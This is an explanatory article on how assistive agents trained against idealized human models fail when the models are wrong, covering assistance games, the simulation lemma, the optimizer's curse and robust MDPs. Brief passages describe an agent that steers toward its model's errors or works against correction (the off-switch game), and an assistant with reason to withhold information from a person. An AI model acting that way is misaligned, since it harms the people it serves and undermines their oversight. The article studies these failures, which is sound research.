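# How agents trained on idealized models of people behave when the models are wrong

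## Training an agent against a model of a person

Software that works alongside people has to anticipate them. A driving system must predict what other drivers will do, and a desktop assistant must predict which file its user wants. Engineers often write a mathematical model of a person, or learn one from data, and train the software against it because a computer can simulate millions of encounters, far more than the software could have with real people. The resulting software can be mathematically optimal for the modeled person, but the real people it later meets misjudge odds, change their minds and act on beliefs the engineers didn't know about.

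*When Humans Aren't Optimal*, by Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, shows what can go wrong using a self-driving car that is waiting to turn left at a yellow light as an oncoming car approaches. Suppose the other driver would make the light 95% of the time by speeding up, but failing could mean a ticket or a crash, so slowing down is still the better choice on average. A self-driving car that assumes drivers usually make the better choice will turn, but a driver who likes risk will keep coming. The error is in the car's model of the driver, not in its planning.

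A mismatch like this may do little harm, if the software just helps less than its designers hoped. It may also leave people worse off than if they had no software at all. A more serious possibility is that the software becomes worse for people as it gets better at the task its designers set. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms from decision theory.

### Decision problems and policies

The standard description of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward, a number measuring how good each step is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now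 is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Its value is the average discounted sum of rewards the agent collects by following it. Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, which is one with the highest value. A policy is optimal with respect to a particular MDP, so if the transition rule changes, a different policy may be optimal.

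If the agent cannot see part of the state, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent then keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

With a second player, the value of a policy depends on what that player does. A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed behavior, and it may score poorly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper, but paper loses if that person notices and switches to scissors.

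### The assistance game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, applied these methods to helping people. In their "hidden-goal MDP", a user has a goal, such as reaching a folder on a computer, and an assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal. Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the user a second player, who may go out of their way to teach the agent. Researchers now call both models assistance games.

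An assistance game has a set S of world states, separate action sets for the human (Aᴴ) and the agent or robot (Aᴿ), a transition rule T, and a discount factor γ. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters. A parameter θ from this set stands for what the person wants, and the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) says how good a step is for someone who wants that. A starting distribution P₀ supplies the first state and θ. The person sees θ and the agent does not, although both know P₀. Then they act, step after step, and both receive the same reward. If πᴴ is the person's policy and πᴿ the agent's, their joint return, written here as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write it, is

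J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where E is the average over starting points, random events and random choices. The agent has no goals of its own in this setup. Everything it gets wrong, it gets wrong through ignorance of θ or through a bad model.

The person and the agent do best together with the pair of policies that maximizes J. To reach this optimum, they would have to agree on their policies before the person learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". A designer cannot choose the person's policy, but can assume some πᴴ and compute the agent's best response to it.

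In their toy example, a person cares about paperclips and staples. The weight on paperclips is θ, which is between 0 and 1, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human model is that people make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot starts with every θ equally likely and sees the person make two staples. Its belief is now spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. At that average, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

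Suppose the person really has θ = 0.8 and made staples because the staple wire was nearer. The ninety staples are worth 18 to them, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50.

### How a fixed human model simplifies the game

Once the designer fixes πᴴ, the second player disappears. Finding a best response to a fixed human policy is the same problem as solving a single-agent POMDP, a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to work by Shah and colleagues in 2020. The hidden part of the state is θ. The person's behavior goes into the transition rule, averaged over what they might do:

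T′(s′ | s, aᴿ, θ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

with the sum running over the person's actions. From the agent's side the person is now part of the physics, like gravity or friction.

The agent also uses the human model to interpret what the person does. After the person takes action aᴴ, the agent multiplies its old belief in each θ by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the modeled probability that someone who wanted θ would take that action in state s, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A mistake in πᴴ therefore distorts both the agent's forecast of what the person will do next and its interpretation of what the person has just done.

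None of this requires the person to be rational. Fern and colleagues allow the user's policy to be suboptimal in any way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the original assumption of rationality. The mathematics still works for a clumsy or forgetful person if the model has the same flaws. Problems come from misspecification, meaning a difference between the model an agent was trained on and the people or world it encounters.

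The single-agent form also carries a guarantee. If doing nothing is among the agent's options, then the best response can never score worse than no agent at all, since the policy of always doing nothing was a candidate and did no better. Fern and colleagues make the same point about their framework: it keeps the assistant idle unless some action is expected to lower the user's costs. But the expectation is the model's, and the guarantee covers modeled value, which is what the policy should achieve if the model is right. It does not reach true value, which is what the policy achieves where it actually runs. (A designer who distrusts the model can plan for the worst case over a whole set of models, which turns the problem into a robust MDP.)

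### What the models assume about people

Human models tend to idealize people in the same few respects, the first being that the person has a stable reward function and knows what it is. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the reward parameter θ never changes and the person knows it from the start. But someone shopping for a sofa often has no settled preference to consult. They find out what they like by sitting on several, and a month later they like something else. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop part of this assumption by letting θ change every round, as long as the changes do not depend on how earlier rounds went. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well when the changes may depend on earlier rounds. Such dependence is common, as when a listener's taste drifts toward whatever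 a music assistant has been playing.

Some critics doubt that there is a reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motives do not reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that treating values as a utility function is already a moral commitment, and a false one, because values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale. Philosophers still dispute this, and engineers won't settle it, but it matters in practice because Bayes' rule always gives probabilities that add up to 1 over the set Θ. If somebody torn between two careers fits no θ in the set, the agent will still favor whichever θ fits least badly, and it can become nearly certain of it.

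Then there is the matter of how the person chooses. The strict assumption is that they always take the best action. The usual softer one is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, the sum runs over all available actions, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions is better by 1 point, a person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time.

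The formula is popular for decent reasons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from satisficing, or settling for good enough. The Boltzmann formula follows from assuming that a person's average reward falls short of the best by a certain margin, and nothing else about how they choose. The margin determines β. The formula remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice in RLHF is to treat β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

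The formula cannot produce a consistent mistake. Kwon and colleagues had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Participants overwhelmingly built the stable tower. No positive β fits that choice, because every positive β makes the unstable tower more likely. The closest the model can get is β = 0, which makes the two equally likely. In their driving study, most people stopped at a yellow light even when it had only a 5% chance of turning red, and the best-fitting model had them overestimating that chance.

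The formula's predictions also depend on how the designer lists the options. The formula comes from Luce's choice axiom, which psychologists wrote for distinct alternatives, but *LESS is More* (2020) points out that a robot usually faces a continuum of paths, many of them nearly identical. If someone is equally happy to walk around a table on either side, but the robot's list has three slightly different paths on the left and one on the right, the formula predicts left with probability 75%. The noise can also affect the agent's own behavior. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant can have a reason to withhold information because the person is Boltzmann-rational.

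Designers normally compute Q, the value of an action to the person, using the true transition rule, and so also assume that the person understands how the world works. Many people turn a thermostat up to 30 degrees because they think the room will warm faster. An assistant that assumes they understand thermostats will conclude that they like a room at 30 degrees.

People who are still learning also break this assumption. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant that tries to help a person who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. The person's early choices are experiments, so they are weak evidence of what the person would prefer once informed. Across 100,000 simulated runs for each type of learner, assistance generally helped when the assistant had the correct model of how the person learns. When its model was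 of a person who already knew the payoffs and made only random mistakes, assistance could be worse than none.

In the formal game, both players also know P₀, so they share a prior. But the buyer of a kitchen robot doesn't know what its makers assumed about the average household. If a vegetarian takes out a frying pan and the robot fetches bacon, she can't tell how strong a hint it would need to revise its guess. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out a case where no hint is strong enough. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person is simply building and not trying to send signals.

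Suppose the person wants A and places a block at the side. This doubles the odds on A, because a builder of A would certainly have done this and a builder of B would have done it half the time. If the robot initially gave A a 20% probability, it now gives it 33%. It still favors B, so it completes B by placing its block on top. If the person had started with the top instead, the robot would have completed B by filling in the side. The robot completes B whenever it starts with more than a two-thirds probability on B, even if it assumes a more rational person.

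A wrong prior can do much less harm than that. Fern and colleagues analyze assistants that only make offers, which the user is free to ignore. If such an assistant treats all N possible goals as equally likely, it will make at most log₂ N bad offers, even when some goals are in fact more likely than others. With 128 goals, that is at most seven bad offers. This bound holds only if the assistant is right about which offers a user with a given goal would accept. The block-building robot has no chance to correct a wrong guess, because its one move finishes the structure.

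Last, the two players have to follow the same convention. An empty cup pushed to the edge of the table can mean "refill this" or "take this away", and either works well if everyone in the household knows which. Emmons and colleagues note that an assistance game may have several optimal pairs of policies, since there may be several ways to communicate, and that some of these pairs rely on codes no ordinary person would use. For example, someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer takes it for the temperature, not for a message from her assistant. An agent that plays its half of one optimal pair may do very badly with a person who plays half of another. Lazarski and Fisac hope that players will converge on conventions that stand out, as two people who must meet but haven't set a time might both try noon. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume no common language and have both sides learn one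 from repeated play. Separate theoretical work covers a related mismatch between literal humans, who simply pursue their goal, and pedagogic humans, who also choose actions that show the agent what the goal is.

### Benign, harmful and adversarial failure

Knowing which assumption is false is not enough to tell how bad the result will be. That requires comparing what the person achieves alone, the agent's value according to the model, and its actual value with the real person.

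A failure is benign if the agent loses some or all of its expected benefit but leaves the person no worse off than with no agent. It is harmful if the person ends up worse off than with no agent, though the policy was not steering toward its model's errors. In an adversarial failure the policy does steer toward the places where its model is wrong, or works against correction, so that stronger optimization lowers true value. No malice comes into this. An optimizer looks for high scores, and some of the highest scores in a flawed model are there because of the flaw. (Resistance to correction has its own small model, the off-switch game, in which an agent can let a person turn it off or prevent it.)

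The word "adversarial" is also commonly used for attacks, in which an outside opponent studies a finished agent and searches for a situation where it breaks down. The opponent's search, rather than the agent's own optimization, leads to the failure. A successful attack proves that a weak spot exists, but it is poor evidence that the agent would have reached it while trying to help.

Suppose a person working alone at a bench scores 5. An assistant watches, guesses which tool the person needs next and hands it over, which adds 2 if the guess is right and subtracts 2 if it is wrong. Under the assistant's model of the person, its guesses are right 95% of the time. The expected score with help under that model is therefore 5 + 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 6.8, compared with 5 without it, so the best response to the model is to hand over the tool.

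With a real person, the assistant's reading is right only 60% of the time, so the true value is 5 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 5.4. Most of the predicted gain is gone, but the person is still slightly better off, so the failure is benign. With a more unusual person, the assistant is right only 30% of the time, the true value is 5 + 0.6 − 1.4 = 4.2, and the failure is harmful. An assistant that knew it was right only 30% of the time could have left the person at 5 by not acting, so the weak cues alone don't explain the harm.

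Whether an error in the model is harmful depends on the stakes as much as on the size of the error. With gains and losses of 2, the assistant breaks even at 50% accuracy. If a wrong tool instead causes a loss of 10 because it ruins the workpiece, the assistant needs 83% accuracy to break even. The modeled value is then 6.4, so the assistant still hands over the tool, but the person whom it reads correctly 60% of the time gets only 2.2 on average.

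Suppose the assistant can also rearrange the tools. Its human model came from recordings made at a tidy bench, where people who reached for something close by always took the tool they needed. The model therefore treats a close reach as certain evidence of which tool the person needs, and a far reach as doubtful evidence. An assistant that optimizes over layouts will push all the tools up against the person's hand, because the model predicts perfect readings and a value of 7 for that layout. In the resulting heap, the person grabs whatever is on top. With five tools, that is the right one about one time in five, and true value drops to 5 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 3.8. For the person whose true value was 5.4 before, the extra planning raises modeled value by 0.2 and lowers true value by 1.6. This is an adversarial failure, and it would happen even with a small penalty for moving the tools, since any penalty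 under 0.2 still leaves the new plan ahead in the model.

Designers can prevent some of this by limiting what the agent can do. In one of Fern and colleagues' experiments, twelve graduate students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch things while an assistant opened doors for them. A wrongly opened door left the user no worse off than having no assistant. The assistant cut users' actions by more than half; one that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%, and one that opened doors at random would still have cut them by 25%. When an assistant's actions are this harmless, a bad model of the user can make it less helpful but can do little other harm. The second experiment, set in a kitchen, lacked this protection because the assistant could fetch and heat ingredients, and the user could not simply ignore the results.

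### Two tests

The first test of any such agent is a comparison with no agent, because comparing two agents can hide the fact that one of them doesn't help. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants to help a simulated builder put up houses in the video game Minecraft. Working alone, the builder finished about 71% of a house in 200 actions. With an assistant trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, it finished about 72% in 203 actions. With their own AssistanceZero, it finished about 80% in 158. Without the solo result, the PPO assistant would look somewhat less helpful than AssistanceZero, when in fact it was no help. A solo baseline can also be set too high. Fern and colleagues measured savings against a user who works alone without error, and they note that this understates how much the assistant helps, because real users working alone make mistakes.

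This test separates benign failure from harm, but it cannot detect steering. To detect steering, researchers have to vary how hard the agent optimizes, through longer training, deeper search or a wider choice of actions, while keeping the human model fixed, and record modeled and true value at each step. In the tool example, a better planner that can only hand over tools makes the same choice as before, and the person it misreads 70% of the time stays at 4.2. Once it can also move the tools, modeled value rises and true value falls. An experiment that trains a single policy to completion and reports a single score with real people can establish harm, but it cannot show whether a weaker optimizer would have caused less.

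## What theory guarantees when the model is wrong

Comparing an agent with no agent requires running it with real people, and designers want to estimate beforehand how badly that could go. If they know roughly how wrong their model of people is, they can derive an upper bound on how much the agent loses. The bound is often too loose to be useful, but the reasons it is loose explain much about how agents trained on models fail.

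### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 while studying how agents explore unfamiliar environments. It depends on how wrong the model is, measured here by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a modeled driver brakes 95% of the time in some situation and the real driver brakes 90% of the time, the distance in that situation is 0.05.

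Suppose this distance is at most ε in every situation. When the transition rule includes the person's behavior, the model's rule P̂ and the real rule P also differ by at most ε, because the world responds to a given human action in the same way in both. Suppose also that the reward at each step lies between 0 and Rmax. Any policy's total discounted reward is then at most Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax/(1 − γ).

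Now take one policy and run it both in the model and with the real person. Call its values from state s V̂(s) and V(s). The immediate reward is the same in both, and the rest of the difference splits into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

with both sums running over the possible next states s′. The first sum is the cost of mispredicting one step. The model puts at most ε of the probability in the wrong place, and no two states differ in value by more than Rmax/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γεRmax/(1 − γ). The second sum is whatever disagreement remains from the next state onwards. If Δ is the largest disagreement at any state, then

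Δ ≤ γεRmax/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and so Δ ≤ γεRmax/(1 − γ)².

Δ bounds how much a single policy's value can differ between the model and reality. A designer wants to know how much worse the model's optimal policy performs in reality than the policy that is actually best there. The actual best policy may be worth up to Δ more in reality than in the model. In the model, the model's optimal policy is worth at least as much as the actual best one, but it may be worth up to Δ less in reality. So it loses at most 2Δ, or 2γεRmax/(1 − γ)².

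If ε = 0.05 and Rmax = 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 9, and a policy can earn at most 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 990 and a policy can earn at most 100, so the bound is uninformative. An error of 0.05 is also small for a model of people. If nine people in ten built the stable tower in Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking task, the Boltzmann model's best forecast of 50% would put ε at 0.4. The bound at γ = 0.9 would then be 72, although a policy could still earn at most 10.

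The lemma covers misinterpreting people's behavior as well as mispredicting it. Its proof works for any rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does, including a rule that infers a person's goal from their behavior. Other proofs bound the error in the inferred goal itself. A wrong prior over goals adds to the loss, and so does a reward that depends directly on the person's action. Such a reward alone raises the bound at γ = 0.9 from 9 to 10.

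Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step, which soon adds up to more probability than there is. They instead track how much the modeled and real distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. This gives the exact worst case for a single policy:

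Rmax/(1 − γ) − Rmax/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.05, the new bound is 3.1 at γ = 0.9 and 83 at γ = 0.99, compared with 4.5 and 495 for the old bound. Doubling the new values to cover the model-optimal policy gives 6.2 and 166, so the guarantee is still vacuous at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr prove that their worst-case bound is exact in a problem with only two states, one that pays 1 at every step and one that pays nothing. For example, the user in an assistant's model might never abandon the task, while the real user has a 5% chance at each step of giving up for good. At γ = 0.99, the modeled value is 100 and the true value is about 17. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that tighter analysis has little left to offer, so improvement has to come from training the model toward a different objective.

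*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a less demanding version of the lemma, in which ε is the model's error averaged over the situations that the policy visits in the model. Errors in situations the policy never visits there don't affect ε, which helps an agent that stays close to the situations in its data. But the policy determines which situations count, and an optimizer can choose a policy that leads to situations the model gets wrong. The assistant that heaps tools against a person's hand has an excellent model of tidy benches, but its own actions make the bench untidy, so the model is less reliable there.

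These bounds don't distinguish harmless failure from harm, because they compare the agent with the best possible agent. They can be rearranged to show that the true value of the agent's policy is at least its modeled value minus Δ. If this lower bound exceeds what people achieve alone, which a designer can measure before building anything, the agent cannot leave them worse off on average. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this guarantee requires the modeled value to exceed the measured solo score by 3.1 points out of 10. At γ = 0.99, the required margin is 83 points out of 100, which few assistants reach even in the model.

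### The optimizer's curse

A model's errors may be roughly random rather than worst-case, too high for some plans and too low for others. Such errors may cancel across all plans, but they don't cancel for the plan the optimizer picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

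Suppose several options are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when there are 2 options, 1.54 when there are 10, and 2.51 when there are 100.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. For the best option, the difference between estimate and true value averages zero, because that option was not selected for its estimate.

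The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Disappointment alone is harmless. If the options are equally good, the analyst has lost nothing by picking the one with the luckiest estimate. True value suffers when some options are harder to estimate than others. Suppose an assistant can follow a familiar plan, which it correctly values at 1, or choose among unfamiliar plans that are all really worth 0 and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. It takes whichever looks best:

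| Unfamiliar plans considered | Average modeled value of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.00 |

This is an adversarial failure in miniature. A wider search raises modeled value and lowers true value, although every estimate is unbiased.

Errors that all the plans share do less damage, because they don't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of a set of plans for developing one oil field, all valued using the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. Much of the error in a human model is shared in this way. If a user is clumsier than the model assumes, nearly every plan goes worse than expected, and the best one may still be the best. The dangerous plans are those that depend much more on the false assumption than the others do.

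Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose experience suggests that unfamiliar plans are worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate of 2.5 with a standard error of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, and the familiar plan ranks higher. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. The question is fair for a designer whose model of people is already wrong, because the prior would probably come from the same source as the model.

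### Optimal control without a safety margin

The simulation lemma assumes that rewards are bounded, which also limits the damage from a small error. A famous example from control engineering, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, lacks that protection. It steers a system that obeys linear equations under normally distributed noise, with penalties that grow as the square of the deviations. The controller cannot observe the system's full state, so it acts on an estimate from a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of the system. This combination is optimal if the model is right.

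Engineers knew that a controller of this type that can observe the full state tolerates large errors. It stays stable, for instance, if the motor pushes twice as hard as the model assumes. In 1978 John Doyle proved that once the filter is in the loop, there is no guaranteed margin at all. His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let m be the real strength of the control relative to the model, q the weight on good performance as against effort, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The system can be stable only if

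m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

When q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable if the motor is 6% stronger than modeled, and when both are 10,000, an error of just 0.01% is enough. Raising q gives performance more weight relative to effort, so in this example, pushing harder for performance makes the controller more fragile.

The counterexample means that engineers have to check the margin of each LQG design, though it doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter might make a controller somewhat more robust but less close to optimal. An assistance game isn't an LQG problem, but an assistant also has to infer something hidden, using the same model that it plans with. Doyle's result is a warning against assuming that a tolerance for error will remain once the assistant has to make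 that inference.

### Planning for a set of models

In a robust MDP, the designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every transition rule they consider plausible, and looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is as good as possible:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) ]

Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy and then picks the least favorable rule in the set.

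Suppose an agent can either rely on a person, which yields +10 if the person comes through and −10 if they don't, or take a safe action that yields 5. If the designer assumes that people are 90% reliable, the expected reward from relying is 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent relies. If the real person is 60% reliable, the expected reward is only 6 − 4 = 2. A robust agent that allows for any reliability from 60% to 90% compares the worst case for each action, 2 for relying and 5 for the safe action, and chooses the safe action. It would rely on the person only if every reliability it allowed for were above 75%. When the person is 90% reliable, the robust agent gets 3 points less than it would expect from relying.

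With more than one step, the agent needs a version of the Bellman equation, the formula that defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out the robust version at about the same time:

V(s) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

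where the minimum runs over the set 𝒫(s, a) of plausible distributions for what follows action a in state s. A computer can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, just as in an ordinary MDP.

The formula is correct only if the adversary may choose separately at every state and for every action, a condition Iyengar calls rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without this condition, even computing how badly one fixed policy could do is NP-hard in general. In the proof, only one state gives a reward, and the adversary tries to keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. The longest delay comes from a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a network contains such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem.

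### People are not rectangular

Rectangularity fits people badly because one person's traits show up in many situations. For example, someone who is forgetful at the stove is also forgetful at the sink. Iyengar gives the example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The same unknown proportion governs two successive events, but rectangularity lets the adversary choose a different proportion for each.

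Suppose a robot brings tea or coffee every morning to a person who always wants the same one, and the robot doesn't know which. If the uncertainty set treats the two actions separately, the worst case for tea is a coffee drinker and the worst case for coffee is a tea drinker. Both actions then have a worst-case value of 0, although no single person would turn down both. Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, the worst case is still chosen separately for each state, but the same preference must apply to every action in that state. A robot that tosses a coin is then right half the time, whichever drink the person prefers. Robust policies may need to randomize like this, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

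The coin-tossing robot still never learns anything. Grand-Clément has an example with the same structure, in which the agent returns to the choice every second step and earns a reward of 1 for choosing correctly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, tossing a coin every time guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37, out of a possible 4.74. Tossing it once and then using the result to choose correctly from then on guarantees 4.29. This advantage depends on the person having a fixed taste. If the set also includes someone who wants tea on a random half of mornings, remembering the first result doesn't help with that person, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37.

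Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguish uncertainty that is the same at every step from uncertainty that can change between steps. Fixed uncertainty suits a person with stable habits and is easier to estimate from data, but planning with it seems hard. They therefore estimate the set of possible transition probabilities as if the person's habits were stable, and plan as if those habits could change at any step. The resulting guarantee also holds for a person whose habits are stable, but it can be needlessly cautious. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that relies on watching people to learn what they want, because the plan allows for the possibility that what it observes at one step won't hold at the next.

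Recent work tries to relax the condition. Grand-Clément shows that some form of rectangularity is close to the weakest assumption under which the step-by-step method works. Grand-Clément also covers special sets that do without it, including one that allows only a limited number of departures from the model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single overall limit on how far the transition rule can stray. It argues that the known hardness proof does not apply when that limit is small, because the proof needs sets large enough to contain completely different worlds. A limit on total departures seems a natural way to describe a person who mostly behaves as modeled. For the s-rectangular case, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops faster solution methods.

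Distributionally robust methods are less pessimistic. Here the designer has probabilities for the different models but doesn't fully trust them, and plans for the worst set of probabilities instead of the worst model. Suppose the person in the earlier example is either 90% or 60% reliable, and the designer puts the chance of 90% somewhere between 60% and 80%. At worst, relying is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, so the agent relies, where the plain robust agent took the safe 5. If that chance could be as low as 40%, relying would be worth only 4.4 at worst, and the agent would play safe. (In reinforcement learning, "distributionally robust" often just means a robust MDP whose set surrounds an estimated distribution. Domain randomization, common in robotics, is milder again, since it trains for good average performance over many varied simulations.)

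### What caution costs

Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on problems in which an agent must decide when to stop a random process and collect a reward. He generated the processes at random, with 100 or 200 states, estimated their transition rules from simulated data and built sets of rules meant to contain the true one with a given probability. With that probability set at 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated rule was exactly right. In the worst case over the set, it earned more than two and a half times as much. The two policies differed in only a few critical states, which may be why the robust policy lost so little when the estimate was right.

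That is encouraging, but it comes from three runs on artificial problems that Iyengar calls preliminary. The comparison also favors the robust policy, which by definition does best in the worst case. There is no reason to expect 15% in a task with people. In the reliability example, the robust agent gives up 3 of 8 points, or 38%, when the person is as reliable as the designer hoped.

Computing time is a smaller worry. Nilim and El Ghaoui write that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost", because it adds only a logarithmic factor to the computation. In Iyengar's timings, a robust solution took about twice as long to compute as an ordinary one for problems with 500 states and nearly five times as long for problems with 2,000, though he had not optimized his code.

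### When the truth lies outside the set

A worst-case guarantee applies only if the agent's set contains the true transition rule. In one of Grand-Clément's exercises, the reader proves that a robust policy achieves its guaranteed value with at least the probability that the set contains that rule. An agent whose set covers reliabilities from 80% to 95% relies on the person, which guarantees a value of at least 6 within that range. If the person is 60% reliable, the agent gets 2, the same as an agent that took no precautions. If the person is 30% reliable, it gets −4.

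Designers usually build the set from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, uses past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. Iyengar's sets are built similarly and shrink as observations accumulate. Suppose a designer has watched people 10 times and they came through 9 times. By Iyengar's formula, the lowest success rate in the 95% set is about 67%. At that rate, relying on people is worth less than 4, so the agent takes the safe option, worth 5. After 100 observations with 90 successes, the lowest rate in the set is about 84%. Relying on people is then worth more than 6 even in the worst case, so the agent does so.

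This is sensible if the user is like the people in the recordings. If the designer recorded practiced colleagues and the user is a newcomer who succeeds 60% of the time, the extra data make things worse. Both sets exclude the true value, but the larger one was wide enough to keep the agent choosing the safe action. The 95% covers sampling error, the luck of which observations the designer got, but not a change of population or a user who behaves differently because the agent is there.

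The same issue decides whether robust planning can prevent steering. Suppose the designers of the assistant that can rearrange tools build a separate set of possible accuracies for each layout. They have many recordings of tidy benches and none of heaps, so the set for a heap contains every accuracy from 0% to 100%. The worst case for heaping the tools is then 5 − 2 = 3, which is less than the 5 the person scores alone, so the robust assistant leaves the tools where they are. But suppose the designers instead group their data by how far the person reached. Close reaches are common in the recordings and were always informative, so the set for close reaches is narrow and sits near 100%. The assistant then heaps the tools as before, with a guarantee based only on data from other layouts. To prevent this, the set has to be wide wherever data are lacking, and someone has to identify those cases.

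### Worst cases and typical cases

All these results describe what could happen, but not how often it does. An error of 0.05 in the chance that a user takes one of two equally good routes to the kitchen does no harm. The same error in the chance that the user gives up for good can lose the agent 83 points out of 100. The simulation lemma gives the same bound for both because ε measures only the size of the error, not its consequences. Doyle's counterexample and the hardness proofs also don't show how often the problem arises, because each needs only one carefully built case.

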